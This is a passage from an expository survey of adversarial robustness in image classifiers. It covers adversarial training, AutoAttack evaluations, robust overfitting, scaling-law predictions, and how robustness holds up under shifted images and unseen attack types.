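Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which altered image has the highest loss. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the attack has found the true maximum. ReLU networks are not smooth, and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

Mądry and colleagues tested the approximation by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs produced altered images that were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, and therefore that a network trained against PGD would resist all such attacks.

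Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% under a twenty-step one. (Small networks failed altogether. Some that could learn the task from unaltered images gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.)

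At larger budgets, a network trained against FGSM alone can learn to resist only that one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues saw such networks fail completely against PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, at a budget of 12/255, a network trained with FGSM labelled 80.2% of unaltered test images correctly but got 0.0% right under a strong set of attacks.

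The failure did not show in the clean accuracy. Two one-step methods designed to prevent it reached 30% and 32% accuracy under the same attacks, with clean accuracies of 63% and 71%.

Adversarial training takes much more compute when the attack uses several steps per image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures this compute in forward passes, which are single runs of an image through the network. An ordinary training step takes about three. With a ten-step attack, the attack alone takes about 20, and the rest of the update brings the total to 27, or nine times as much as an ordinary step.

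### Weak attacks overstate robustness

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and weaker attacks can leave a larger gap between the two. PGD is a fairly strong attack, but Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common reasons it fails: its fixed step size, which needs tuning for each network, and the cross-entropy loss.

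Suppose a network's logits for an image are 500, 200 and 100, with the first class correct. The softmax probabilities of the other two classes are too small for the usual number format, so the computer stores the three probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0. The gradient of the loss is then zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. The network looks robust only because it is so confident. Dividing its logits by 100 changes none of its predicted labels but makes the attack work again.

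Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that ignores the scale of the logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits overall. In the example, the value is −(500 − 200)/(500 − 100) = −0.75, and it stays at −0.75 after the division by 100. An attack succeeds when the value becomes positive.

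Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a variant of the new loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps the useful ones, so it needs no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. All but one had a lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. The exception differed by 0.03 points. One CIFAR-10 network, with a published robust accuracy of 31.4%, labelled 89.5% of images correctly under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0% under the version with the new loss. Robust accuracy for the network of Mądry and colleagues dropped only from 47.0% to 44.0%, so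 their conjecture about PGD was nearly right for that network.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, turned this test into a public leaderboard with fixed L∞ perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation for each image, because such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. They also accept results from outside attacks, and if one of these produces a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, they list the lower figure. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

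### A defence that passed AutoAttack

In August 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan) reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, close to that of the best adversarially trained networks. With light adversarial training, the paper reported 78%, which would have been a record by about five points.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier receives several copies of an image at different resolutions, each with random noise, jitter and colour changes. It makes predictions from many of its layers, not just the last, because an attack that makes the final layer predict "car" for a picture of a dog often leaves earlier layers still predicting "dog". A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by rescaling them and then taking the median or k-th highest score for each class, so that one very confident layer can't determine the label alone.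 Image changes optimised to fool this classifier often looked like the target class to people, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan took as a sign of real robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 test images. They confirmed that AutoAttack left a high accuracy, then built a stronger attack in stages:

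| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + images made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the single change that caused the largest drop was replacing CrossMax with a plain average during the search, then giving the images it found to the real classifier. CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradient. The random noise hid it further, which is why RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers. None of these techniques was new. An existing check, which plants adversarial examples near every image and counts how many an attack finds, would also have revealed the problem, because the original attack found them for only 60% of images.

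The first version of the re-evaluation had a serious error. Each round of the attack measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the changes could grow to 160/255, twenty times the limit, and that the reported accuracy near zero depended on these oversized changes. The table comes from the corrected version. Fort also gives a preliminary figure above 20% for a stronger version of the defence on CIFAR-100, which is better than 14% but less than half the original claim. Zhang and colleagues could not test the 78% version because its developers had not released it. The 78% figure shouldn't count as a record, since the other figures fell when retested.

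### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually stays level or improves however long training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight changes. After that, accuracy on attacked test images gets worse while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. The network is learning to resist changes to the particular photographs it trains on.

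They measured this on four datasets, with PGD as the attack:

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Rice and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost robust accuracy by stopping training early. They held back 1,000 training images, tracked robust accuracy on them, and kept the version of the network that scored highest. They also tried penalizing large weights, masking parts of images and blending images together, but none of these, used alone, worked better than early stopping. Larger networks were more robust overall but still overfitted.

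Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. TRADES, a popular variant that penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and attacked images, had a reported score of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, well above plain PGD training. That score came from a network saved partway through training, and it fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same architecture and attack. Much of the apparent improvement from three years of new algorithms came from choosing a better time to stop training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that a small ResNet still peaks early and then declines.

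### More images than CIFAR-10 has

Overfitting suggests a shortage of data, and Schmidt and colleagues had argued in 2018 that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification. Results from Rice and colleagues support this. They added 500,000 web images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, and reached 59.8% robust accuracy with early stopping, compared with 53.3% for the same kind of network without the images. The extra data was the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping alone. Croce and colleagues mark leaderboard entries that use extra data because it gives such a clear advantage.

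Generated images work too, and they removed the limit on quantity. Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators trained on CIFAR-10 to ask how far more data, larger networks and more computing power could take adversarial training. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas called scaling laws, which predict the loss from the size of the network and the dataset. One of them has the form

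$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains with unlimited amounts of both. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match perfectly.

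According to the fit, the best use of ten times the computing power is to make the network about 3 times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large. By this rule, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights and 70.7% robust accuracy, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Using the same amount of computing power, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.6%. Their largest run used 500 million training images, most of them generated, compared with 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. It set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

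The same formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect generated images. Getting close to that would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Scaling this method clearly brings poor returns, but the plateau is much less certain. The record network took a little over 10^21 operations, so the prediction extends the curve about a billionfold. It also rests on one family of networks, one dataset and one training method, and a better method could have a different E.

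### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed the object named by their label. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three team members then labelled the originals.

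The people did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals. They got roughly 64% of the attacked images right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. If people got all of the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four human labellers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network. For example, one attacked horse no longer looked like a horse to them. The other invalid images were too ambiguous to show any class clearly. Fort reports a similar result from a lecture, where the audience saw two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most chose "road" for a house and "mountain" for a sea. Two hand-picked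 images are weak evidence, but they involved a different defence.

So an attack with a budget of 8/255 can change what people see in a 32-by-32 image, and a perfect score on this benchmark is probably impossible. But the invalid images explain only a minority of the network's errors. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and leaves 1,902 errors on images that people could still label. The close match between 90.5% and the plateau may be partly luck. The attack was optimised against the network rather than the people, and attacking a different network would have produced different images. The three people who labelled the images also worked on the study.

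### The records in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. These were the leaders in July 2026, with the average loss of clean accuracy across all networks for which an ordinary version of exactly the same architecture had a published score:

| Dataset and budget | Leader's robust accuracy | Leader's clean accuracy | Average clean accuracy lost |
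| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8.5 points |

The loss of clean accuracy is largest on CIFAR-100. The averages include many old networks, and the top-ranked networks lose less. But about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks were trained on extra data, which also raises clean accuracy, so the comparison may understate the loss. The best ordinary networks of any design reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

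All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after its adversarial training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, perhaps from an older copy of the leaderboard, but that network is less than two points behind the leader. Progress has been faster on ImageNet, where the one network that Croce and Hein tested at the same budget in 2020 had a robust accuracy of 27.6%.

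The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, but this doesn't prove that progress has stopped, because researchers may have stopped submitting networks. The best listed CIFAR-10 network still mislabels about one attacked image in four, on the dataset and type of attack that its developers trained it for.

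## Adversarially trained networks on shifted images and unseen attacks

A deployed classifier receives images from cameras, hospitals and websites other than those that supplied its training data, and attackers may use methods it was not trained against. The training objective gives little reason to expect the robustness measured on leaderboards to hold under those conditions.

### What the objective constrains

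Adversarial training computes the loss only on images within the perturbation budget of a training image. With a budget of 8/255, about 10^3,780 images surround each CIFAR-10 training image, so the 50,000 training images cover at most 10^3,785. There are about 10^7,398 possible images. Two networks could therefore have the same training loss and agree on fewer than one in 10^3,600 of all possible images.

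This count alone doesn't show how robust a network is on new images. Ordinary training constrains a network only on the 50,000 training images, yet it still produces networks that work on new photographs. Similarly, nearly all test images lie outside the neighbourhoods searched in adversarial training, yet the best CIFAR-10 networks withstand attacks on about three quarters of them. Robustness therefore spreads from training images to similar ones. The training objective doesn't guarantee that it spreads further, so how far it spreads can only be determined by experiment.

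An attacker can leave the neighbourhoods searched in training by starting from a different kind of image or by changing a familiar image in a different way. For example, an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 photograph to change by up to 8 steps, for a total of 24,576 steps. Changing only 20 values by 100 steps each adds up to 2,000 steps, less than a tenth of that total. But each change is more than twelve times the limit, so training under that limit never covered such an image.

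### Starting from an unrelated image

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, attacked classifiers with images that belonged to none of the classes the networks were trained on. They took a photograph, a digit or a patch of noise and altered it within a fixed limit to try to make the network give it a randomly chosen label. These images have no correct label, so the researchers measured the target success rate, the share of attacks that produced the chosen label. For comparison, they ran the same attack on each network's own test images.

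They tested two kinds of robust training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues. The other, convex polytope relaxation, calculates an upper limit on the loss that any change within the budget could cause, and trains the network to lower that limit. For many individual images it can then prove that no attack within the budget will succeed. These are the target success rates in per cent (VOC12 is a collection of photographs of everyday objects):

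| Starting images | MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, provable training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, provable training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network's own test set | 1.5 | 0.6 | 22.9 | 15.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 97.2 | 72.1 | 44.9 | 23.4 |
| VOC12 photographs | 99.3 | 68.7 | 54.9 | 26.4 |
| Other photographs from the web | 95.4 | 58.4 | 46.3 | 19.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 79.0 | 87.9 | 29.1 |

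On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, attacks from noise succeeded almost four times as often as attacks from CIFAR-10 images, and the network's average confidence in the chosen label was 0.86. The MNIST networks did far worse. The provably trained one was attacked with the same budget as in training, and its success rate still rose from 0.6% to 72.1% when the attack started from ImageNet photographs. A proof about a digit covers the neighbourhood of that digit and no others. (The provably trained CIFAR-10 network faced a budget of 8/255 but had trained with 2/255, because training with 8/255 left it with a clean accuracy of only 27.1%.)

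The fourfold figure applies only to randomly chosen target labels. When Sehwag and colleagues aimed for the label that the network considered least likely, attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded about 5% of the time from its own test images and 5% to 12% of the time from unrelated photographs and noise. Even with random targets, attacks that started from MNIST digits succeeded 5.1% of the time, less often than those from CIFAR-10 images. On the same architecture without any defence, attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time from both familiar and unfamiliar images. Adversarial training therefore halved the success rate for unrelated photographs, a much smaller gain than on CIFAR-10 images.

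Part of the difference also comes from the task itself. To relabel a photograph of a cat, an attacker has to overcome the training that taught the network to call it a cat. The unaltered noise images started with an average confidence of 0.52, so the attacker had less to overcome.

Three other defences had little robustness even on unshifted images. On ImageNet's own photographs, 99.4% of attacks succeeded against adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of original and attacked images. Feature squeezing and MagNet, two programs designed to detect adversarial examples, missed nearly all of them regardless of the starting image.

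### Getting past the detectors

These attacks can also evade a detector for unfamiliar images. Sehwag and colleagues tested ODIN, which divides the logits by a large constant, changes the image slightly to raise the confidence, and flags the image if the resulting confidence is low. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN caught more than 78% of unaltered images from each unfamiliar source. After an attack with a budget of 8/255, it caught 18% to 31% of the photographs and digits, and with a budget of 16/255 it caught at most 3%.

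The detector relies on low confidence, so an attack that makes the network confidently choose a label also gets past it. A second detector, which used a network trained to give even probabilities on artificial unfamiliar images, missed at most 47.5%. Even an attack with an unlimited budget could not get that figure close to 100%, but the researchers suspect that this was because the network's gradients were uninformative. A stronger attack might do better, as happened when AutoAttack broke several defences.

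They also tested a commercial content-moderation service, using only the scores it returned. They started with 30 images of digits, clothing and noise that the service rated safe. They could alter every one to receive each of the service's four objectionable labels, with an average confidence of 0.7. An attacker could use such images to overwhelm human moderators with false alarms. In another test, they printed custom signs and got a traffic-sign classifier to label them as real signs of their choosing in 95.2% of attempts. The classifier was 98.5% accurate on its test set, which contained only traffic signs.

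The partial fix combines adversarial training with an extra "background" class for unfamiliar images. Its loss is

$$\alpha\,\tilde{L}(x_{\mathrm{in}}, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{L}(x_{\mathrm{out}}, y_b)$$

where L̃ is the adversarial training loss, y is the correct label of a familiar image, and y_b is the background class. Nguyen and colleagues had also used an extra class, but their training did not search for the worst image near each example. With only 5,000 ImageNet photographs as background examples, the success rate of attacks from other ImageNet photographs fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. When the background examples came from VOC12 instead, it fell to 15.8%, so the protection carried over to another collection of photographs. Using all four sources of background images worked best and cost at most 3.1 points of clean accuracy. The researchers say plainly that robustness to every possible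 unfamiliar image remains the hard part.

### Harmless unfamiliar images become harder to spot

A year later, the same group reported a side effect in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020). They put several detectors on top of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one, set each detector to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, and counted the ImageNet photographs it failed to flag. The attacks in the table had to both get past the detector and produce a chosen label.

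| Detector | Ordinary network, unaltered images | Adversarially trained, unaltered images | Ordinary network, attacked images | Adversarially trained, attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODIN | 24.7% | 72.8% | 100.0% | 49.2% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2% | 58.6% | 97.1% | 57.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% | 46.0% | 88.7% | 47.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 31.1% | 68.6% | 100.0% | 65.6% |

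"Reducing Network Agnostophobia", like outlier exposure, trains the network to give low confidence on example images that belong to none of its classes. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's internal features for an image are from those of the nearest class.

Adversarial training improved all four detectors under attack but made them much worse on unaltered images. ODIN missed about one noise image in eight on the ordinary network and nearly all of them on the adversarially trained one. Song and colleagues plotted the features from the networks' last convolutional layer and found that CIFAR-10 images formed separate groups in the ordinary network but overlapped with unfamiliar images in the adversarially trained one. Adversarially trained networks are also less confident on their own test images, which probably contributes, because a threshold that accepts 95% of those images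 has to be low and so lets more unfamiliar images through.

On the adversarially trained network, ODIN caught attacked photographs more often than unaltered ones. This is presumably because the attack also had to produce a particular label, and the changes needed for that made some images easier to flag. Only 20% of attacks on this network both evaded ODIN and produced the chosen label, compared with 100% on the ordinary network.

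Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on who supplies the images. A classifier for a wildlife camera will receive many images of animals that aren't among its classes and few from attackers, so the third column of the table matters most for it.

### A problem with no robust answer

The results so far come from changing the starting image. Changing the type of attack can do even more damage, and for some problems no classifier can resist two types at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for an artificial task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

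$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1)$$

Here η = α/√d for some constant α. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02. A single weak feature is almost useless because its mean differs by only 0.04 between the classes, while its standard deviation is 1. But the sum of all 10,000 features has a mean of +200 or −200, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time.

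An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.04 can move every feature by up to 2η. This barely changes the strong feature but can shift the sum of the weak ones from +200 to −200. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2, the total change across all features, can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attack but fails under the L1 attack, and the reverse is true of one that uses the sum.

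Mixing the two kinds of feature doesn't help. The L∞ attacker can shift the weak features of a class +1 input to the averages of class −1, and the L1 attacker can flip the strong feature of a class −1 input. The resulting inputs have different correct labels but exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. Averaged over both attacks, the error rate of every classifier is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same label. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for L∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts.

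The theorem shows that "robust features" are robust only to a particular kind of change. Photographs are much more complicated than this task, however, and may not involve the same dilemma.

### Two attacks instead of one

Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on CIFAR-10 to resist L∞ changes of up to 4/255. It labelled 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between an L∞ change and an L1 change for each image, and to 8.7% when the choice was between an L∞ change and rotating the image by up to 30 degrees while shifting it by up to 3 pixels.

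How much accuracy a network loses on an unseen attack depends a good deal on which attack it was trained on. A network trained only on L1 changes still had 53.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose either norm. One trained only on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under the L∞ attack. Training on L∞, the most popular norm, worked badly here.

The obvious remedy is to train on both attacks, by running both on each image and training on whichever altered version has the higher loss. Accuracy against an attacker who could choose between L∞ and L1 changes rose to 61.1%. Without any trade-off, it could have been 66.2%, the L1-trained network's accuracy against L1 changes alone. For L∞ changes and rotations, joint training reached 65.7%, up from 8.7%, but took about twice as much computation as training on one attack.

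But an attacker can also combine attack types. Tramèr and Boneh used a fraction of the permitted rotation and a fraction of the permitted pixel change, with the two fractions adding up to one. This lowered the accuracy of the jointly trained network, which had trained on both attacks but not on their combination, from 65.7% to 56.0%.

Training on three norms failed differently on MNIST, where the networks learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. This works for digits because most of the image is black. A small L∞ change to a black pixel has no effect. A larger change to a few pixels can still cause an error, but gradient-based attacks cannot find it because the gradient at a black pixel is zero. The networks seemed robust to all three norms during training, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced their accuracy to about half.

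### Fog, snow and warped pictures

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, studied photographs and included changes that a norm describes poorly. They trained 48 networks on 100 of the ImageNet classes, against eight attacks. Three attacks used the common norms, and the other five warped the image, altered its JPEG encoding, or added fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. The program adjusted the fog and snow to cause as many errors as possible, and light snow adjusted this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

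Comparing such different attacks requires a common scale. For an attack A, Kang and colleagues add up a network's accuracy at six attack sizes and divide by the best accuracy that training against A itself achieves at those sizes:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

A score near 100 means that the network does about as well as one trained for that attack. The last column below averages the score over the six attacks other than L∞ and L2, for networks trained with increasing L∞ budgets:

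| L∞ training budget (of 255) | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Average score against six unseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The scores against L∞ attacks and unseen attacks both rise as the training budget increases to 4. Raising the budget from 4 to 16 adds another 17 points against L∞ attacks but lowers the score against unseen attacks by 5 points and clean accuracy by 9. Anyone who tested only with L∞ attacks would pick the network trained with a budget of 16 and miss both drops.

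According to the paper's abstract, existing defences provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". Its figures look somewhat better, because training with a modest L∞ budget tripled the average score from 14.0 to 42.3, and L2 training raised it to 50.7. Even so, on these figures a high L∞ score is not a measure of general robustness. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computing power of L2 training and reached only 50.9. AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each training image and involves no attack, raised a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

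*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that, even within a single norm, robustness learned at one perturbation budget carries over poorly to others, and that training with a large budget lowers accuracy on both clean and mildly attacked images. Training a separate network for each budget works, but the amount of training grows with every budget added.

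Another approach, purification, tries to remove the attack from an image before classifying it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that a purification defence tuned only on L∞ attacks reached 65.11% accuracy under L1 attacks and 73.57% under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. These figures are high for attacks not used in tuning, but they come from the developers' own tests, and defences that process an image before classifying it have a poor record against attacks that outsiders design for them.

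### Seven hundred networks on other images

The largest test of both shifted images and unseen attacks is *OODRobustBench*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023). They evaluated 706 robust networks. 187 came from RobustBench or other published research, and the rest were their own. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with L∞ or L2 attacks, or on ImageNet with L∞ attacks.

The dataset-shift tests kept the norm and budget from training but changed the images. Each network was tested on four other collections of pictures with the same classes, such as art and newly gathered photographs, and on 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. That makes 23 shifts across the two datasets. The four collections and the corruptions each count for half of the overall score. The unseen-attack tests used the original test images with a larger L∞ budget, a different norm,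 two attacks limited by a measure of visual similarity, one that changes colours, and one that warps the picture.

These are robust accuracies, in per cent, for some of the CIFAR-10 networks trained on L∞ attacks:

| Network or method | Original test set | Shifted images | Unseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on images from a diffusion model | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 69.5 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
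| HAT | 60.9 | 35.1 | 30.2 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| PGD training with early stopping | 53.5 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Fast one-step training | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.8 |

The first network did best on the original test set, but under attack it got fewer than half of the shifted images right. Its accuracy without an attack fell less, from 93.2% to 76.0%. *Generalist++* (2025) reports a similar figure for a small adversarially trained ResNet, which labelled 75.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at the most severe level of corruption without an attack.

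Averaged over all networks, dataset shift lowered robust accuracy by 18 points for CIFAR-10 with L∞ training, 20 for CIFAR-10 with L2 training and 27 for ImageNet. Unseen attacks lowered it by 18, 42 and 22 points, respectively. Some shifts were much worse than the average. For the CIFAR-10 networks with L∞ training, robust accuracy fell by 30 points under fog and 32 under reduced contrast.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that more robust networks lose more under shift, and therefore that progress on the standard test brings diminishing returns. This is true in percentage points, since the most robust network in the table, listed first, loses 26 points on shifted images and the last loses 18. But the first keeps 63% of its robust accuracy and the last keeps 58%, so the more robust network does at least as well proportionally. Under unseen attacks, the first keeps only 51% and the last keeps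 57%.

### Reading the fitted line

For most dataset shifts, a network's robust accuracy on the original test set predicts its robust accuracy on the shifted images well. (Clean accuracy follows a similar pattern in ordinary networks.) For the four other picture collections, the fitted line for CIFAR-10 networks with L∞ training is

$$\text{robust accuracy on shifted images} = 0.64 \times \text{original robust accuracy} - 6.3$$

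A network with 50% robust accuracy on the original test set should get 25.7% on the shifted images, and one with 70% should get 38.5%. Each 10-point gain on the original set corresponds to a 6.4-point gain on the shifted images. Even a network with 100% on the original set should get only 57.7% on the shifted images. If robust accuracy on the original set levels off near 90%, as Bartoldson and colleagues predict, the expected accuracy on the shifted images is 51.3%.

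With corruptions included, the predicted ceilings for dataset shift are 66% for CIFAR-10 with L∞ training, 71% for CIFAR-10 with L2 training and 43% for ImageNet. For unseen attacks they are 52%, 35% and 52% respectively. These figures extrapolate well beyond any existing network and assume that future methods will resemble current ones. The fit is also weaker for some shifts, including noise, fog and contrast, and weaker still when the poorer networks are left out. No one checked how many of the shifted and attacked pictures people could still recognise, so some of the missing accuracy may be out of reach for any classifier. I'd trust the slope more than the ceiling. For fog on ImageNet the slope is about 0.1, so a gain of 10 points on the benchmark brings a gain of about one point in fog.

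The benchmark is a much weaker guide to accuracy under unseen attacks. Robust accuracy under one norm is a fairly good predictor of robust accuracy under a larger budget or another norm. But among CIFAR-10 networks with L∞ training, it has almost no relation to accuracy under the warping attack or under one of the two attacks limited by visual similarity. Years of rising leaderboard scores have therefore brought little or no improvement on warped images.

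A few networks depart from the trend. HAT, a method designed to reduce the loss of clean accuracy, loses 46 points when the images contain Gaussian noise, while the average network loses 9. This drops it from 22nd place on the original test set to 57th overall. Hypersphere embedding, which changes how the network compares an image's features with each class, climbs from 70th place to 3rd because it scores about 16 points above the fitted line against unseen attacks. This gain is promising, but the attacks may have been weak because they couldn't use this network's gradients effectively. The benchmark doesn't rule that out.

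Most other remedies moved networks along the line without raising them above it. Extra training data raised robust accuracy everywhere. Larger networks gained a lot on the original test set but much less against unseen attacks. Methods built for shifted images without an attacker gave no protection against attacks. CARD-Deck, then the leading method on RobustBench's list for corrupted images, labelled 83.5% of the shifted images correctly without an attack and 0.5% under attack. For a small ResNet with ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 64.6% and 30.2%.

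### Evidence that robustness carries over

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that robustness generalises to unseen domains. A domain is a source or style of image. The PACS dataset, for instance, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. They trained each network on all domains but one, with an L∞ budget of 2/255, and ran AutoAttack on the domain they had left out. They did the same with tissue images, training on images from some hospitals and testing on images from another.

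| Dataset | Robust accuracy, training domains | Robust accuracy, new domain | Clean accuracy, new domain | Robust accuracy of an ordinary network, new domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 76.0% | 56.7% | 75.3% | 0.3% |
| OfficeHome | 52.3% | 34.0% | 52.2% | 0.0% |
| VLCS | 58.8% | 47.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Tissue images | 83.3% | 61.0% | 91.4% | 0.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 52.9% | 4.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

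In the first four rows, robust accuracy falls by 12 to 22 points, close to the average fall in *OODRobustBench*. Both papers describe the result accurately and differ mostly in what they compare it with. Alhamoud and colleagues count 57% on a new style of picture as a success because an ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy anywhere. Li, Wang and colleagues compare the result with the same network's score on its original test set, so they see a similar fall as a failure.

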